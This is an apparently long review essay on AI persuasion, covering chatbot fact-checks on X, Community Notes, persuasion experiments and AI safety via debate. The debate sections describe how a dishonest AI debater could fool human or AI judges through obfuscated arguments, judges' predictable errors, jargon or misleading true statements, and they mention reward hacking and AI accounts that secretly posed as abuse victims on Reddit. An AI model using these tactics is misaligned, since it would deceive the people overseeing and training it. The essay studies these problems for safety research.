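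The kind of mistake people made helps to separate dependence from general distrust. Almost all the decline in accuracy came from fake items, which participants increasingly accepted as real, while their accuracy on real items was stable. Growing distrust would have made them reject more real news. They also agreed with the AI more often over the weeks. Eighteen of the 67 people in the final sample started out sceptical of the AI and came to feel it was teaching them, although the group's unaided accuracy was not improving.

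Relying on the AI was reasonable in this study because the researchers had already removed the six items it misjudged. In other settings, people who leave the checking to a chatbot will repeat its mistakes and have no help when it is unavailable. A chatbot that asks questions might teach more than one that supplies answers. Participants whose AI asked more guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards (r = 0.29), but the researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies, so a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

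## AI fact-checks and arguments in public use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to read what the AI wrote. Outside a study, people choose whether to consult a chatbot and can scroll past its answer. Users of the social media site X have asked AI bots to check posts more than a million times, and one bot agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But the typical answer appears on a screen only a few dozen times, and the studies of these requests did not measure whether the answers changed beliefs on the site. AI has not visibly shifted public opinion either, although an effect of the likely size would be too small to see.

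### Asking a chatbot to check a post

A user who doubts a post on X can reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?" Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform, then posts a public answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied requests for Grok and Perplexity to fact-check posts. They have since revised their figures, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report the latest count as 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

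The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, chance could easily explain the difference of 1.4 percentage points. The fact-checkers disagreed so often that no bot could have matched all of them. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, the Grok bot on X did worse, agreeing with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers.

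A bot that matches the professionals on average can still be unreliable on a given post. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts they both rated. Bots are particularly weak on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok's answers were inaccurate and contradicted each other.

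In a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In the experiment with purpose-built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers, a chatbot's perceived politics had made little difference. People may react more strongly to a famous brand with a famous owner than to an unfamiliar chatbot.

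### What people want from the answer

Many people use Grok on X for purposes other than fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in many languages from March to May 2025, just after Grok became available in X's threads. Only 17.8% of the requests were for verification, while 36.6% were for information, 12.5% concerned a debate, and 9.9% were jokes.

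Some users who appear to ask Grok for verification are tagging it to mock the person who wrote the post. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". A language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues had excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so the share depends heavily on how researchers define insincere use. People who tag Grok to ridicule a claim already reject it, so a rebuttal gives them another argument without changing their minds. It might still affect the person who wrote the post or other readers.

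Grok often confirms a claim instead of rebutting it. In Wack and Warren's main sample, it gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. These verdicts can correct mistaken doubt about accurate claims, and they may offset some of the general distrust that fact-checks of false claims can cause. The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own judgment, but Perplexity's model agreed with about four fifths of the clear verdicts in a sample that the researchers gave it.

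The answers also tend to be less specific than those in the debunking experiments, where evidence appeared to account for most of the effect. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches.

In the 2025 exchanges, the median reply from Grok appeared on users' screens 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users asked only once. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers had only a sample of the exchanges and would have missed many repeat requests.

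### Community Notes

X also has a slower system for checking posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past agree that it is helpful. Every reader of the post can then see it, whereas Grok's answer appears among the replies.

The two systems rarely cover the same posts.

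| | Bobek and colleagues (2025 data) | Wack and Warren (2026 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that users asked Grok to verify: share with any note | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Posts that users asked Grok to verify: share with a displayed note | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Median time for Grok to answer | 2.7 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Median time until a displayed note | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |

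Part of the gap comes from X's rule of displaying only notes that call a post misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X displayed none of them.

Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else could have caused the shortfall, since there was no comparison group of users without Grok. If Grok was responsible, quick answers to individual users have partly replaced slower notes written for everyone. That would be a loss, because *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*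 found that notes limit the spread of falsehoods.

AI can also write the notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that posted 1,614 notes over three months, all labelled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from volunteers. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, probably because the platform let AI writers start later, so their notes collected fewer ratings.

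Volunteers rated these notes. A rater can find a note helpful because it confirms what they already thought, so the study cannot show whether anyone stopped believing a false post.

### From one reader to the public

The effect of a rebuttal on public opinion depends on how many people encounter it. Suppose 2% of the people who believe a false claim meet a rebuttal that lowers their belief by 10 points. Average belief among all believers then falls by

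0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

In a survey experiment, every participant in the treatment group meets the rebuttal, so the average falls by the full 10 points.

The calculation assumes that the 2% are like the people in the experiment, but in public they select themselves. If they already had doubts and wanted to hear the other side, the rebuttal might move them 15 points, and the average would fall by 0.3. If they saw the rebuttal only because someone used it to mock them, it might move them 4 points, and the average would fall by 0.08.

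*Trust the crowd* cites an analysis of more than 7 million X users in the United States and India, which found that contact with fact-checks was largely limited to the heaviest users. People who followed partisan news outlets on either side were less likely to follow fact-checkers. Visitors to the public debunking website also leaned heavily toward one party. The believers a rebuttal might help most may therefore be among the least likely to see one.

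Self-selection also makes the effect hard to measure. If people who consult Grok hold fewer false beliefs than people who don't, Grok may have corrected their beliefs, or more careful people may be more likely to consult it. Only random assignment, or something close to it, can separate these explanations.

Fading shrinks the effect further. If half of the change disappears within a month, the original 0.2 points becomes 0.1. Now suppose a chatbot reaches a different 2% of believers every month, and half of whatever remains of each change disappears each month. The total approaches

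0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4 points,

and average belief never falls further, even if the chatbot keeps reaching new people. If nothing faded, the fall would reach 2.4 points after a year. How long corrections last therefore matters as much as how many people hear them, and the two debunking studies that measured it disagree.

### Field experiments

A field experiment tests people in their ordinary lives, often without their knowing what is being tested. The eight-week study in which a chatbot inserted political arguments into everyday conversations was close to a field experiment, but the researchers paid people to use the chatbot. The arguments had little effect on attitudes.

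*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes a more realistic and more troubling case. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. They posed as, among others, a rape victim and a counsellor for abuse victims. The people they argued with had not agreed to take part, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

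Linch considers the experiment unethical but also unusually informative, because someone who wanted to manipulate the public would lie too. A comment counted as successful if the poster acknowledged that it had changed their view. The results show whether the AI argued better than other commenters, but not how far beliefs moved or for how long. The forum also attracts people who want others to challenge their views, and that willingness is the hardest part of persuasion to arrange elsewhere.

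### Whether AI persuasion has left a trace

In the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026), Tadepalli looked for visible effects of AI persuasion and found almost none. This is surprising because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers, and any campaign or government can now buy access to similar models.

Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the American midterm elections of 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. In key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what we would expect if the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed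 engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand people targeted.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, none of which gained a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, they trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. The points about attention and trust are convincing, but the point about weak beliefs is less so, because AI arguments have also moved people who were fairly sure of a conspiracy theory and people with long-held views on issues they cared about deeply.

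In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot's arguments cost very little to produce, so most of the AI figure presumably pays for attention, and a cheaper or better persuader can save only part of the total.

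But the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence against a small one. Suppose the campaign's chatbot had persuaded a tenth of the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied, and they had switched sides. That 0.17% would change the gap between two candidates by about a third of a percentage point. Nobody could detect such a change when the polls were wrong by four points, but it could decide a very close race.

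Small changes in belief are just as hard to detect. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, two surveys would each need about 245,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points in the average. Attributing a slow change to AI is even harder, because news events and politicians' statements also move opinion over the same months.

Some of Tadepalli's evidence also concerns advertisements and posts from fake accounts, which, unlike the most effective rebuttals, do not address a particular person's reasons. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024 and describes older models. And a party can lose an election for many reasons unrelated to its advertising.

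These objections allow for small effects but are not evidence of them. Large effects are harder to defend, because polls and election results should look different if AI were moving most voters as much as it moves survey participants. Linch gives more weight to this lack of impact than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. This estimate is compatible with AI beating debaters in a text conversation, because Linch's definition of persuasive ability also includes holding attention and building relationships.

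X could measure the effect directly by hiding Grok's answers from a random group of users for several months, then surveying those users and everyone else about the claims the answers addressed. Few other organisations could recruit enough people to detect a change of a fraction of a point.

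## AI debate as a safety tool: the argument and its premises

A rebuttal that slightly changes a few people's views may not show up in an opinion poll. But in AI debate, the audience can be a single judge, whose verdict matters because developers would use it to train the AI.

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. Someone who can't follow a long proof or find the bug in a large program may prefer whatever sounds right, which trains the model to sound right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

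In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the judge with a second AI, as capable as the first. Both AIs see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which one "said the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum, and training over many debates makes winning behavior more common. The same model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. Neither side has to lie, since both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

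### Why honesty should win

The argument for debate has three premises: each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the judge can settle the narrow point on which the debate ends. If all three hold, telling the truth is the best way to win.

Suppose a judge wants the total of 1,024 invoices but has no time to add them up. The true total is $80,000, but an AI called Alice says it is $80,100. Her opponent, Bob, disputes this, so Alice has to give a total for each half of the pile. If the two figures don't add up to $80,100, the judge will notice. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob, who has added up the invoices, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, a single invoice is left. Alice says it is for $150, but the judge looks at it and finds that it is for $50.

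The judge has done ten small additions and read one invoice. A pile of a million invoices would take only twenty rounds. If Alice had told the truth, the debate would have ended at an invoice that matched her figure, whichever halves Bob disputed.

Irving and colleagues generalised this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they require. They modelled the human judge as a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. On its own, the judge can answer only questions it can work out quickly. If one AI proposes solutions, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate, the judge can handle a class of problems called PSPACE, which researchers believe is far larger. This class includes counting the primes below an enormous number and playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited. The theorem assumes perfect debaters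 with unlimited computing power.

The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment in which a machine judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes an improved version, in which debate barely beat combining the judge's guesses from many random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by stopping a debater from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, not in the way the theorem describes.

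### Whether competition keeps debaters honest

Competition gives each AI a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs for being honest, but nobody can measure honesty independently, so the AIs could agree on a lie and both collect the reward.

Competition could also weaken during training. Once both debaters are honest, they have no lies to catch and may lose the ability to detect them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Early results are fairly encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when models were trained on mathematics with an AI judge, debate reduced their tendency to win the judge's approval without solving the problems they were given.

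The original proposal strengthened the incentive by telling judges to vote against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) dropped this rule. The rule makes sense for near-perfect debaters, who would never need to lie. But if both debaters make false statements, catching one is weak evidence about whose answer is right.

### Lies that nobody can locate

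Bob can refute Alice's total because he can add up the invoices himself. A dishonest debater may instead choose an argument whose flaw nobody can find, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020 when they ran debates between people, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debater can win with a false claim, using a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses,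 he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. Alice then splits the range he picked into ten again, and after three rounds his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a thousand. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement, and Alice will win.

Bob could avoid the problem in this case by showing the judge the quick test, but other subjects may have no such shortcut. An earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. That gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written down.

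In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right and loses in proportion to it if she has the direction wrong.

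In a simplified version with one round, Bob gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the statement is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gets a reward at the start if her main claim agrees with Bob's estimate. Bob knows that the number is not prime, so she doesn't get this reward, and Bob has beaten a false argument without finding the flaw.

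But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by casting a little doubt on every part. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it survives even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A mathematical proof in which every line matters is not stable. The protocol is designed to reject such an argument even when it is true, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical steps instead.

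Their guarantee applies on average over many questions, not to every debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists reducing the computing power that debaters need as an open problem.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

The judge must still decide the last point correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a dispute over a large program narrows to which version of a software library is installed, which a judge can look up without understanding the program. Other debates may end on a point that is harder to check. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* adds limited attention, flawed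 reasoning and moral blind spots to the concerns about judges.

Mistakes do the most damage when debaters can predict them. Suppose Alice's honest argument has 200 steps, and the judge gets 1% of such steps wrong. If the mistakes are random, a dishonest Bob who disputes one step will win 1% of the time. But if the judge always gets the same kinds of step wrong, and Bob knows which, he needs only one of them to appear in the argument. If each step has a 1% chance of being one that the judge gets wrong, the chance that at least one does is

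1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, warns that trained debaters may steer toward strange questions on which people are unreliable. A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could therefore side with a dishonest debater in most debates.

Irving's partial solution is to let Bob overrule the judge on a small share of possible questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge made that many mistakes. The right share is hard to know because the questions on which supervisors most need help have no answer key. Irving suggests estimating it by having teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Another option is to raise the share until debate stops being useful, then lower it a little.

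*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. Suppose three judges each get 1% of steps wrong, independently of each other, and the majority decides. The majority will be wrong on only 0.03% of steps, and Bob's chance of finding such a step among 200 falls from 87% with one judge to about 6%. If all three judges have the same blind spots, his chance stays at 87%, so adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models and found that discussion improved accuracy only in the mixed ones.

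Debaters may also exploit how judges react to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that techniques such as jargon and padding shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. Judges who accept debaters' claims without checking them also gain little from hearing a second debater. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judges at spotting wrong answers and the judges checked its objections.

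### How debate differs from debunking

In a debunking dialogue, a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers already consider correct. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers, each rewarded for exposing the other's errors, and the people in charge may not know which AI is right. The person being debunked is defending a view they may have held for years, while a debate judge has agreed to choose between two answers and may have no opinion on either.

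A verdict also only needs to be right when the judge gives it, so it doesn't matter whether the judge still agrees two months later. But small biases matter more than they do in public persuasion. A style that wins a few extra verdicts in every hundred would barely change public opinion, but training would reward it repeatedly until debaters used it routinely.

The persuasion experiments therefore bear on some of the premises and not on others.

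| Finding | What it suggests about debate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People usually move toward the evidence, even against their politics | Judges can accept an unwelcome answer | Whether they choose correctly when both sides offer evidence |
| AI argued unsure people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them | Judges can't be relied on to notice lies unaided | Whether an opponent could expose the lies |
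| Students resisted wrong answers better when they were confident of the right one | Judges need some knowledge of the final point | Whether debaters can narrow a hard question to a point the judge understands |
| Persuaders who made more factual claims changed policy attitudes more | Judges may favour the side that makes more claims | Whether this matters when both sides have the same word limit |
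| A second AI corrected people whom the first had misled | Another speaker can undo a falsehood | Whether this works without a warning and when the liar can reply |

None of these experiments tests whether competition makes AI honest, because no AI in them was rewarded for exposing another's errors. They also can't show whether debaters can find flaws in very long arguments.

Paltering poses a particular problem for debate. The earlier case for a government plot behind September 11 was misleading although every statement in it was true. If Bob disputed any one statement, the debate would narrow to a fact Alice had right. He would have to attack the conclusion she drew from the statements or point out what she had omitted, such as the Kennedy administration's rejection of the 1962 proposal. The judge would then have to weigh several pieces of evidence together, which is much harder than reading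 one invoice. Irving and colleagues had a similar concern and suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine as simply as numbers in a sum, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

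## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

People who read debates between AI systems have usually become more accurate about the question in dispute. They also did better than people who heard from a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In two studies, the judges already held an opinion, and the second debater mainly kept them from giving up right answers. After the debates, judges were still wrong about 30% of the time in one of these studies and 42% in the other.

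### Debates about a hidden text

In one of the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard questions about long texts, along with debates between humans. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that these debates, which lasted one or two turns, did not make people's answers significantly more accurate.

Later researchers let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, describes this kind of experiment. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. The experiment compares debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time.

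In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy and outperformed AI judges in every format.

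Some of this gain may come from the quotations, which show judges evidence they could not otherwise see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, with no text hidden from them. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller in these tests, and that debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

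The judges in the 2023 experiments also had no strong opinion on the questions, so the experiments could not show whether debate works on people who already believe one of the answers.

### Judges with beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. Judges answered before and after each of the 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

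| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 (could be chance) |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. The sceptics did not hold more firmly to their views, which fits the earlier finding that opposed groups usually move in the same direction when given the same arguments.

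Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage was greatest for mainstream judges, but that is because consultancy harmed those judges, not because debate helped them more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up in 60.5% of sessions and sceptics in 39.1%. The sceptics may have been warier of an AI that disagreed with them. The contrast could also be due to chance, since the effect of prior belief did not differ significantly between the two formats in a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers from the same people.

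### Judges of little-known science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and recruited as judges roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about them. Some judges, for example, believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

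Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the published example, one debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replies that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The next table shows how many judges changed their answer in each direction in the two studies.

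| Study and format | Moved from wrong to right | Moved from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Little-known science, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Little-known science, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

In both studies, debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of judges, so debate's advantage came from the last column. A single AI arguing for the truth can correct people on its own, but when it argues for a falsehood, most people need someone else to point out what is wrong. If debate had only made judges stick with their first answer, it would have reduced corrections too.

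The debates probably did move judges toward the truth, although guessing alone could also have raised accuracy. Only 38 of the 92 debate judges were right beforehand, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If everyone had made a new guess after the debate, accuracy would have tended to return to 50%, which would account for more than half of the 16-percentage-point gain. But about half of the 38 judges who had been right would then have switched to the wrong answer, and only 4 did.

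Their final accuracy is less impressive. After the debate, 53 of the 92 (58%) were right, and guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% in about 18% of such experiments.

The direct comparison with consultancy is also inconclusive. Debate judges ended up 9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from 6 points less accurate to 24 points more. Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy gives debate a 19-point lead (interval 2 to 36), partly because the debate group started out less accurate.

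Two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Including them brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, clearly better than guessing. The true gain is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 16. Debate also led consultancy by about 10 points in this larger sample. That lead could still be due to chance (interval −2 to 22), because only 80 people took part in consultancy, but it matches the lead in the COVID-19 study.

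Debate only partly overcame mistaken beliefs. Among the 45 judges in the first group who held a false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among those with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people think about related claims. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same topic, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. The researchers suggest the benefit carried over, but the interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so these judges may have been guessing.

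The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them. At least one of the supposedly true beliefs, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is open to dispute, so judges who doubted it may have had good reasons.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Few people would keep consulting an adviser who was wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen makes consultancy artificially weak. The COVID-19 data show how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If consultants argue for the truth in a share q of sessions, the judges' accuracy is

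84q + 37(1 − q),

which exceeds debate's 70% once q is above about 0.7. People who want a right answer may therefore do better with one fairly reliable AI than with a debate between two equally skilled ones. This assumes that people would trust the consultant as much as they did in the experiment. They might trust it more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

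But debate is mainly a way to train AI, and for training what matters is how much more often an AI wins when it argues for the truth. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges sided with a truthful consultant 84% of the time and with an untruthful one 63% of the time, so arguing for the truth was worth

84 − 63 = 21 percentage points.

The truthful side won 70% of the debates and the other side 30%, so arguing for the truth gave a 40-point advantage, nearly twice the advantage it gave in consultancy. This comparison does not depend on how often consultants are right. In the study of little-known science, the 324 judges were right 58.6% of the time, which implies an advantage of about 17 points for arguing for the truth in debate, compared with roughly none in consultancy.

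The 21-point reward in consultancy is the same kind of truth advantage as in the quiz experiments. When a consultant contradicted the judge's first answer, it persuaded the judge 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. The gap is similar to the one among confident students, and again, the judges who started with the right answer may simply have known more.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

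After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also grouped 216 of their judges into juries of three people who had read the same debate, and counted the votes. The majority answer was right for 43.1% of the juries before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two juries out of 72.

Most of this gain came from the debates, because the groups' members had become more accurate individually. Voting added a few points more. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will be right

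0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 63%

of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. To reach 90% in this way would take about 55 judges. It would take more if the judges shared blind spots, and no number would be enough on a question that most of them get wrong.

Discussion raised people's confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. In one version, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Members' accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

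People who judged debates were still right more often when they were confident. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. A developer who kept only these confident answers would discard nearly three quarters of the total. Confidence was more misleading after consultancy. It rose by 16 points, more than after debate, but accuracy did not improve.

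Rahman and colleagues measured the same thing with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

### When the judge is another AI

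Training on debates may require far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers will probably have AI do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief, either true or false, into AI judges' instructions, then measured the judges' accuracy on the specific statements before and after the same debates.

| AI judge | Given a true belief: before, after | Given a false belief: before, after |
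|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 95.0% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |

Debate moved GPT-5.2 further toward whichever belief it had been given. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the same way. Its changes here could be due to chance, but the pattern recurred when the researchers put copies of it on juries. Psychologists once expected this attitude polarization from people, and the judges with false beliefs also showed backfire. The other three models improved regardless of which belief they started with.

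These models may have been role-playing. They were instructed to respond from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that followed the first instruction more closely would appear resistant to persuasion. The people in the study held their own beliefs, and those who started with false ones improved on average.

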